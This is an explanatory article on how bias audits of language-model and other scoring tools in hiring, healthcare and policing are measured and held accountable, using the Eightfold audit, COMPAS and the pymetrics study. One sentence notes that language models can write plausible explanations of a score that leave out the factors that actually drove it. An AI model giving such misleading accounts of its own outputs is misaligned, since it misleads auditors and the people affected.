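# Making bias audits of language models accountable in hiring, healthcare and criminal justice

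## What a bias audit is and what accountability requires of it

A bias audit is a documented test of whether a system's outputs or decisions differ between groups of people in ways that need justification. Auditors increasingly apply such tests to products built on language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text. Employers use these products to screen job applicants, hospitals use them to summarize patient records, and police forces use them to draft reports. New York City was among the first places in the United States to require bias audits in hiring. Under its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and must publish a summary of the results.

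### A rejected applicant and a passing audit

In July 2025 Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied through Microsoft's website to be a senior technical program manager in "Responsible AI". Two days later she received an automated rejection. Her account appears in the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a lawsuit that she and another applicant, Erin Kistler, brought in a California court in January 2026. They allege that Microsoft used software from Eightfold, whose model scores each application against the job from zero to five, and that employers typically read only the highly ranked applications. Bhaumik says that nobody gave her a copy of the assessment, so she cannot tell whether a low score caused the rejection.

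In March 2026 the auditing firm BABL AI signed off on a bias audit of the same model. Eightfold announced "We passed" in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). The data run from January 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes Bhaumik's application. Among candidates whose sex Eightfold knew, 62.8 percent of women and 60.5 percent of men scored at or above the overall median. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.962. Every group's ratio was above 0.8, and under a US rule of thumb only ratios below 0.8 warrant scrutiny. The comparison by sex covers 23.8 million assessments and excludes another 75 million records, roughly three-quarters of the total, because the candidate's sex was unknown.

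Bhaumik can learn from these figures that women scored slightly better than men across a very large pool, but not how the model scored applicants for program manager posts at Microsoft, where Microsoft set the cutoff between reading and rejecting an application, or whether a person opened her file. Kistler made a similar point to the New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

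An employer gets a document it can post. The trading firm Jump Trading, for instance, hosts the previous year's audit of Eightfold's model, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on its website. But the 2026 results contain no breakdown by employer or job, so an employer cannot use them to check its own hiring. Eightfold learns little new, since it ran the tests itself in January 2026 and BABL AI then reviewed them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can confirm that an independent auditor signed a report within the past year and that the ratios were above 0.8. The department would have to ask for more information to find out whether one employer's use of the tool harmed one group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the documents produced under the law and judged them inadequate as evaluations of bias.

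Eightfold states that no audit can certify a model as free of bias and that this one is meant only to comply with the New York law. The audit also does not contradict the lawsuit, because Bhaumik and Kistler do not claim that the model is biased. They claim that Eightfold compiled reports on them without the notice and chance of correction that consumer-reporting law requires. Eightfold denies this claim.

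### What a language model does inside a decision

Language models score, rank, summarise and draft. In hiring, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) describes AI Ranking, a product from the recruiting-software company Gem. A recruiter writes the criteria and weights each one, a language model scores every résumé against them, and the recruiter sees a ranked list with scores from 0 to 100 percent. In healthcare, a model can condense a long patient record into a page that a clinician reads before choosing a treatment. In policing, some products turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. A person still makes the decisions, but a summary or draft can influence them. For example, if a summary omits a symptom, the clinician may never look for it.

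Older scoring tools each did one job. A formula that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, for example, takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, which an auditor can later compare with what happened. Eightfold's model keeps part of this design. According to an engineer's account that the plaintiffs cite in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a language model first measures how close a résumé is in meaning to a job description. The software then calculates features such as skill overlap, seniority fit, and similarity to people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these into a score, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. Recruiters using Gem, by contrast, can change the task every time they write new criteria.

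That flexibility makes it harder to define what is being audited. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness depends on context, which the company releasing a general-purpose model often does not know. For example, a model trained to avoid racist language might be useless for the socially valuable task of finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. The paper concludes that rules for general-purpose models should demand information about how people use them, rather than a fixed ratio of outcomes between groups. This is persuasive for the underlying model but less so for a résumé ranker, whose use is known. A test of outcomes makes sense there, provided that the auditor tests the settings recruiters actually choose.

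Text output is also harder to audit. An auditor can calculate a selection rate from a ranked list, but not from a patient summary. Raman and colleagues point to automatic transcription in courtrooms, where speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The software's error rate doesn't measure the harm, which depends on whether anyone corrects the transcript before it enters the official record and a judge relies on it.

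### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two wrongs an audit might look for. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A model that gave the same résumé a lower score under a woman's name would be an example. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

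*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) illustrates the second with a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test. Many of the women had already done such work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that Burrows chaired until 2025, secured relief for them in 2021. Burrows stresses that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer may keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists. A recent Justice Department opinion holds that the doctrine pushes employers to favour some groups over others, but Burrows rejects that reading.

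Hiring audits use the term "disparate impact" more loosely. BABL AI uses it as the heading for the statistical gap between groups, which is more exactly called adverse impact. That gap doesn't show whether the screen is justified. A screen with a ratio of 0.75 may be lawful if it measures what the job requires, and a ratio of 0.9 may come from a requirement unrelated to the job.

The audit is also weak evidence about disparate treatment. Eightfold notes that its model receives no demographic inputs, which rules out the crudest form, but a résumé can still reveal sex or race. Bhaumik's first degree, for instance, is from Bryn Mawr, a women's college.

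### Who answers to whom

Several parties stand between a model and the person it affects. A developer builds the model or a product based on it. Often there are two developers, one that trains a general model and one that turns it into a hiring or medical product. The deployer is the employer, hospital, police force or court that uses the product on people. (Raman and colleagues instead count a company that builds a product on someone else's model as a deployer.) An auditor tests the system or checks the developer's tests, and a regulator enforces the rules. The affected person is the applicant, patient or defendant.

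Accountability concerns the relations between these parties. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it in a deliberately narrow way, for studying the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor first informs the forum, which can ask questions. The two then debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

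On this account, publishing an audit is not enough for accountability. Bovens separates accountability from transparency because open information helps a forum but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Eightfold's results page gives an e-mail address for questions about the audit, but an applicant who writes to it has no evident right to an answer.

BABL AI comes closer to being a forum. In the Gem audit, it inspected documents, interviewed employees and could have refused to give Gem a pass. Gem volunteered for the audit, but Bovens allows that an obligation may be self-imposed. However, the auditor judged only whether Gem's testing and paperwork met a list of criteria. No employer had to justify rejecting an applicant, and any penalty would have to come from a regulator or a court.

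Different forums also judge by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether conduct was legal, while a medical tribunal asks whether a doctor met professional standards, so a single audit report will rarely satisfy both.

The reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, is more serious for language models. Outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to a result. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond: hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold its head responsible, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts often choose the first because they then don't have to find the individual at fault. That works when everyone involved belongs to one organisation, but automated hiring involves several, and each can say that another is responsible. Workday, which also sells hiring software,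 faces a lawsuit from rejected applicants. In November 2026 it told the court that it was a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Eightfold's defence, as summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), is that it makes software that employers build into their systems for internal use. Both descriptions may be accurate. An employer may in turn cite the developer's passing audit, which leaves the applicant with nobody who must explain the rejection.

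### Five questions for an audit

Bovens's definition implies that a forum has to know five things. It must know whom the conduct affected, or it cannot tell who has a grievance. It must know which decision is in question, because nobody can justify "the model" in general. It needs the size of the difference to judge how serious the matter is, and the reason for the difference because a justification is a claim about reasons. Finally, it must know who can change the result, or the consequences will fall on the wrong party. An audit is interpretable if a reader can learn all five from its result.

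BABL AI's summary for Gem, which awards a pass in every section, shows how far a conventional audit gets.

| Question | What the Gem summary offers |
|---|---|
| Who was affected? | Results by sex and race. No ratio for groups below 2 percent of the sample, including the 124 Black women. No results for age, disability or seven other protected characteristics. |
| In which decision? | A score above the median, under the default weights, on data from December 2018 to September 2024. No results for interviews or job offers, and none by employer. |
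| By how much? | The lowest ratio is 0.834, for Black men compared with Asian men. |
| Why? | No explanation. The audit criteria demand one only when a ratio falls below 0.8. |
| Who can fix it? | Gem's AI Governance Group, with a named contact. No assignment of responsibility for the criteria and weights that recruiters set. |

The missing explanation matters because it determines who can fix the gap. If the gap for Black men arises because the language model reacts to names, Gem or the company that trained the model has to act. If it arises because the recruiters' criteria reward a degree that the job does not need, the employers should drop that criterion. If the applicants differed in experience that the job requires, the gap may be justified, although an employer might still want to recruit more widely. The ratio of 0.834 is compatible with all three explanations.

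### Two meanings of "interpretable"

In machine learning, "interpretable" usually describes a model whose workings a person can inspect to see how it produced an output. An audit is interpretable if people can understand its report and act on it. Either kind of interpretability can exist without the other. A scoring formula with ten published weights is easy to inspect, but an audit of it could still pool every employer into one ratio, which would not show any employer its own results. An investigator can send a closed model pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, and report that one employer's screening step ranks one group lower. The employer can act on that finding even if nobody has looked inside the model.

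The explanations that Eightfold (2025) offers fall between the two. Its platform can show a recruiter how well a candidate's skills, past work and job titles match the position. This could help a recruiter who doubts a score, but the applicant does not see the recruiter's screen. It would help an auditor only if the listed factors actually produced the score. That needs separate testing, especially with language models, which can write a plausible explanation that omits factors that affected the result.

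Records of scores and decisions, joined to data on sex and race, are enough to show who was affected, in which decision and by how much. Inspecting the model can help explain why. But even a complete view of Eightfold's model would not show what cut-off Microsoft applied to the scores or whether a recruiter read Bhaumik's application.

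## How group disparities are measured, and why the measures conflict

To find out how much a decision disadvantages a group, an auditor usually starts with two calculations:

selection rate = members of the group selected ÷ members of the group assessed

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports selection rates of 58.3 percent for white applicants and 52.5 percent for Black applicants across the jobs that one vendor's software screened. Dividing 52.5 by 58.3 gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

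The four-fifths rule leaves room for judgment. Under guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Justice Department considers the guidelines unconstitutional and that the government may soon withdraw them.

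### Practical size and statistical significance

The impact ratio measures how big a gap is. It doesn't show whether the gap could be luck, and for that auditors use a two-sample test of proportions. The test assumes that both groups have the same underlying selection rate, estimates that rate by pooling them, and works out how far apart two samples of this size would normally fall:

pooled rate = people selected in both groups ÷ people assessed in both groups

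z = (rate₁ − rate₂) ÷ √[pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people assessed in the two groups. If the groups had the same underlying rate, z would fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, so by convention a gap that puts z outside that range is statistically significant.

With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 58.3 and 52.5 percent give a z of 0.83, and chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z is 2.61, and with 10,000 it is 8.25. The impact ratio is 0.90 in all three cases. By contrast, an employer that selects six of ten men and four of ten women has an impact ratio of 0.67, far below the threshold, but a z of only 0.89.

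Almost any gap will therefore be statistically significant for a large vendor, but few will be for a small employer. Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. That test is easy to repeat, but it is stricter than the wording of the guidelines. If 10,000 Black applicants face the lower rate in the example, 580 fewer are recommended than would be at the white rate, which an agency could reasonably call a practical difference.

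*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the choice between dividing two groups' selection rates and subtracting them can affect the result. The gap in the example is 5.8 percentage points, and the same gap between rates of 10 and 4.2 percent would give an impact ratio of 0.42. The ratio can also look harmless when nearly everybody passes. Selection rates of 98 and 90 percent give a ratio of 0.92, although members of the second group are rejected five times as often.

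### Errors and the people they hurt

Selection rates don't show whether the tool picked the right people. To check that, an auditor has to compare each prediction with what happened afterwards. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The figures below use counts from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, part of a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. "Higher risk" means a score of 5 or more, and the outcome is a new arrest within two years.

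| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | New arrest ÷ everyone | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Higher risk ÷ everyone with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Low risk ÷ everyone with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | New arrest ÷ everyone at higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

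The false positive rate and the predictive value both involve the 805 Black defendants whom the tool wrongly rated as higher risk, but they divide by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of defendants who do not reoffend whom the tool rates as higher risk, so it matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. A judge looking at a higher-risk label needs the predictive value, which is the share of such labels that turn out to be correct.

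Calibration compares outcomes across groups at every score rather than above a single cutoff. A tool is calibrated within groups if, among the people to whom it gives a 30 percent risk, about 30 percent of each group have the outcome. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. A calibrated tool can still have unequal predictive value, which is the share of people labelled higher-risk who have the outcome. If most of one group's higher-risk members score 5 and most of another's score 10, the label will be right more often for the second group, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both.

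Which error matters most depends on the decision. In bail, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, while a false negative can release someone who goes on to harm another person. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Those estimates count costs across the whole system, but the jailed defendant is harmed only by the false positive. Some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets support, so a score that is too low can deny a person that support.

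In medicine, a false negative leaves a sick patient untreated, and a false positive subjects a healthy one to needless tests or drugs. In hiring, if "positive" means that someone would do the job well, a false negative is a capable applicant whom the employer rejects. The employer can check how the people it hired perform, but nobody finds out how the rejected applicant would have performed, so the employer usually cannot calculate a false negative rate. This is one reason hiring audits rely heavily on selection rates.

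### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the risk scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

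Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Flores and colleagues, a group of academic critics, found that COMPAS satisfied calibration. Neither reply contradicted ProPublica's error rates, because the two sides used different measures and each was right on its own. ProPublica had itself published the predictive values of 63 and 59 percent.

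Critics also objected that the cutoff was too low and that only scores above 7 should count as high risk, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance in error rates remained at that cutoff. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data set, which put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1 percent instead of 36.2. The mistake inflated the base rates and predictive values in the table above but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the correction matters more for the vendor's measure than for ProPublica's.

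### Why the measures conflict

Better data could not have settled the argument, because the four measures in the table are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN true positives. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives Chouldechova's identity:

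FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, and since six in ten flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 300 people will reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of 0.17.

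A developer could raise the false positive rate of the lower-risk group to 0.40 as well, by flagging 280 of its 700 non-reoffenders. But only 180 of that group's 460 flags would then be correct, or 39 percent, and a judge would be wrong to treat a flag the same way for everyone. The original tool also fails the comparison that hiring audits use, because it gives the favourable low-risk label to 50 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.71. More generally, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that when base rates differ, a tool can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that any classifier forced to have equal selection rates in such cases must make large errors on at least one group.

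By one calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most but not all of the gap ProPublica found between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, at the levels ProPublica reported for all defendants together, its false positive rates under the identity would have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent.

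The gap can still do harm when its cause is mathematical. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a court jailed every higher-risk defendant for 30 days and released the rest, then on ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, compared with 7 days for white defendants who would not have reoffended.

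### The result of Kleinberg and colleagues

Chouldechova's identity concerns a single cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

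A few lines of algebra show why. Within a group, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated tool, the group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y + x) = x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, both groups can satisfy the equation only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody that rate as their score meets all three conditions but is useless.

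Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The result applies however the scores are produced, so replacing a formula with a language model or a human judge does not avoid it. But it assumes an outcome that either happens or doesn't. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an artificial example of numerical prediction in which calibration and balance hold together, even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictions are imperfect.

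### What an audit has to state

Since a tool can pass on one measure and fail on another, auditors have to state which measure they used and why it suits the decision. For a tool that helps decide who stays in jail, there is a strong case for using the false positive rate, because a false positive could put someone in jail wrongly. The false negative rate is more suitable for a tool that decides who gets a follow-up scan. Auditors of a résumé ranker may have only selection rates to work with. They should then make clear that they compared how often each group was selected, and did not test whether the ranker overlooked capable people in one group more than in another.

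The audit should also report the measures it did not choose. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that a study that uses a single measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. A reader who has the base rates, the cutoff, and the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group can calculate the other measures.

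The base rate is itself a measurement and may be biased. COMPAS was tested against arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rate for Black defendants is too high, and a tool can look equally reliable for both races when it isn't. Hiring records have a similar weakness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalize the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which are experiments on how employers treat comparable applicants.

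### Whether this makes fairness arbitrary

One objection is that if every tool fails some reasonable test, an auditor can always find a test the tool passes, and a critic can always find one it fails. Kleinberg and colleagues partly agree. They write that outside a few narrow cases any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", and they don't recommend a way to choose among the tests.

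In practice the conflict is often milder than the theorems suggest. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that if small differences between groups are acceptable, many models nearly satisfy several criteria at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real data sets with similar results. The identity shows that the conflict can be mild when a tool is very accurate. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, a tool with a predictive value of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05 in both groups would have false positive rates of 5.2 and 3.2 percent. Most people would probably accept that difference, but COMPAS was far less accurate, and with a tool like it the choice of measure determines who bears the errors.

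Developers also can't use the theorems to excuse every disparity. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses more illness in one group, raises more false alarms in that group, and is right less often when it flags someone in that group as ill. Different base rates alone would not force that pattern. The tool may work worse for that group, perhaps because its developer had less data about them, and the developer should have to explain the disparity.

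The remaining disagreement is about values, such as how many people a court may wrongly detain to prevent one offence. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". People can give better and worse reasons for their answers, and courts and legislatures regularly settle such questions. The main risk of arbitrariness is that an auditor or vendor will pick the measure after seeing the results. An audit can guard against this by fixing the measure, the cutoff and the acceptable gap in advance, and by naming the person who chose them, so that a defendant's lawyer or a regulator knows whom to challenge.

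## What averages and single scores hide

Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 applications for a warehouse job and 1,000 for a finance job, and the same tool screens all of them.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 (group A) |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

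An auditor who pools the two jobs finds equal selection rates for the two groups. Within each job, though, the ratio of selection rates is far below the four-fifths threshold, and with a z of 8.9, neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The tool favors group A for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, and the warehouse preference does nothing for a group A applicant in finance.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disadvantage that a group faces in every job. Suppose one job selects 60 percent of applicants from group A and 80 percent from group B, while a more selective job selects 30 percent from A and 40 percent from B. In both jobs, A's selection rate is 0.75 times B's. Each group sends 2,000 applications, but A sends 1,500 of them to the less selective job and B sends 1,500 to the more selective one. A's pooled selection rate is then 52.5 percent and B's is 50 percent,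 so A looks slightly favoured. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Four million applications, one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues looked for hidden disparities of this kind in 4.2 million real job applications, which 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk, and a model trained on the play of at least 50 current employees decided whether to recommend them. The tool was not a language model, so the size of the disparities may not carry over to software that reads résumés, but pooling results can hide disparities there in the same way.

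| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Impact ratio in the study's table | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.870 | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.839 | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.916 | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.962 | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |

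Every pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, as it did in the vendor's earlier analysis, but 10.6 percent of the positions analysed show adverse impact against Black applicants when each position is examined separately. Those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications, partly because large positions attract more people and a gap reaches statistical significance more easily in them. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

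Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. Without it, 136 positions (17.6 percent) show adverse impact against Black applicants. The uncorrected count may matter too, since an agency can investigate a single employer without testing all the others.

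The table gives two ratios for Black applicants, 0.90 and 0.839. The 0.90 compares two overall selection rates. The 0.839 appears to be an average of the ratios in individual positions, where each group is compared with whichever group did best in that position. This would explain why white applicants, the most-selected group overall, have 0.962 rather than 1, since other groups had higher selection rates in some positions. In the warehouse example, each group has a ratio of 1.00 in one job and 0.67 in the other, so both would average 0.83. Averaging the ratios shows some of the disparity that pooling cancels out, but 0.839 is still above the 0.8 threshold. Averages by occupation also pass, except in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants.

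*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, states that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to positions where the system "discriminated against" them. The share of applicants is actually 30.7 percent, and 26 percent is the share of applications. The phrase "discriminated against" is also stronger than the study supports, because the researchers could not determine whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

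### People whom every employer rejects

An impact ratio compares groups, so it cannot show whether the same individuals are rejected each time. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 percent were rejected from all four, an outcome Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. The tool rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each decision had been independent at that rate, only about 3 percent of these applicants would have been rejected four times. The observed rate was still significantly higher than a more careful baseline that Bommasani and colleagues built from each position's own rejection rate. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, but that is only about 21 people.

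Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor session could count against somebody at several employers. This may explain why rejections clustered on the same applicants. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were about as scattered as they would be if each company had decided independently.

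When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But applicants would need to apply to about 25 related positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study had no separate measure of ability, so some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose.

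Language models may produce the same pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) had models choose which of two applicants to interview, and reports that the models' biases are correlated and lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion.

### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

About 60 percent of the pymetrics applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and applicants could decline to answer. Laws can also limit the collection of demographic data. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting it, to stop them from using it to discriminate.

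Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to understate the problem, because the counts exclude affected applicants who did not state their race and all positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis for Black applicants. The percentages, however, could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

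One remedy is to estimate race, for example with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data on surnames and places to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans. But errors in these estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another of equal size, and the estimates put a random fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates become 56 and 44 percent, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79.

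*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites research showing that, in practice, BISG often makes disparities look smaller than they are because its errors are correlated with outcomes. A newer method corrects for this, but it assumes that a surname has no effect on the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded factors. That assumption is risky when the audited language model reads the applicant's name.

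Auditors also need to separate the effect of missing data from random variation between samples. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that choose among methods for reducing bias. Hiding race and sex labels from those methods changed the audit's recommendation in 37.3 percent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a fresh random sample changed it in 53.8 percent. Tomar used the full labels to measure the results, so the experiment does not show that an auditor can measure a disparity without them.

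### How many people a breakdown needs

Disaggregation has a price, because each comparison rests on fewer people. Suppose an employer selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, a ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 percent significance level needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

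people in each group, and a slightly more exact calculation gives about 390. The 80 percent chance is known as the test's power. With 30 people per group, the power falls to about 12 percent. Halving the gap to five points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 1,560 per group.

Few single positions come close. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, but only 3.6 percent of applicants identified as Black, so an average position would have about 86 Black applicants.

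Simulations in *KAISEN* (2026), which covers clinical risk models, suggest that a medical audit needs between 8,000 and 12,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates. One reason is that a false negative rate counts only patients who had the outcome being predicted, and most patients did not. The median subgroup in the study's data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

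If a group is too small, an audit cannot find statistically significant bias against it, even when the tool rejects every member. For example, if a tool selects half of all applicants, the probability that it rejects all four members of a small group by chance is one in 16, or 6.25 percent, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how high the rejection rate must be before a test can detect bias.

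A reader can easily mistake such a result for a finding of no bias. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the subgroup as unresolved and reporting its size, the raw disparity, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or combine similar groups. If harm still seems likely, the auditor has to rely on other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply its output. The 124 Black women for whom the Gem audit gave no ratio should be treated as unresolved, because the audit neither found a disparity against them nor ruled one out.

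### Intersecting groups and opposite biases

The cancellation in the warehouse example can also happen between groups. If an employer selects 60 percent of white women and Black men but 40 percent of white men and Black women, and the four groups are equally large, then men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 50 percent. Separate tables for race and sex would therefore show no disparity.

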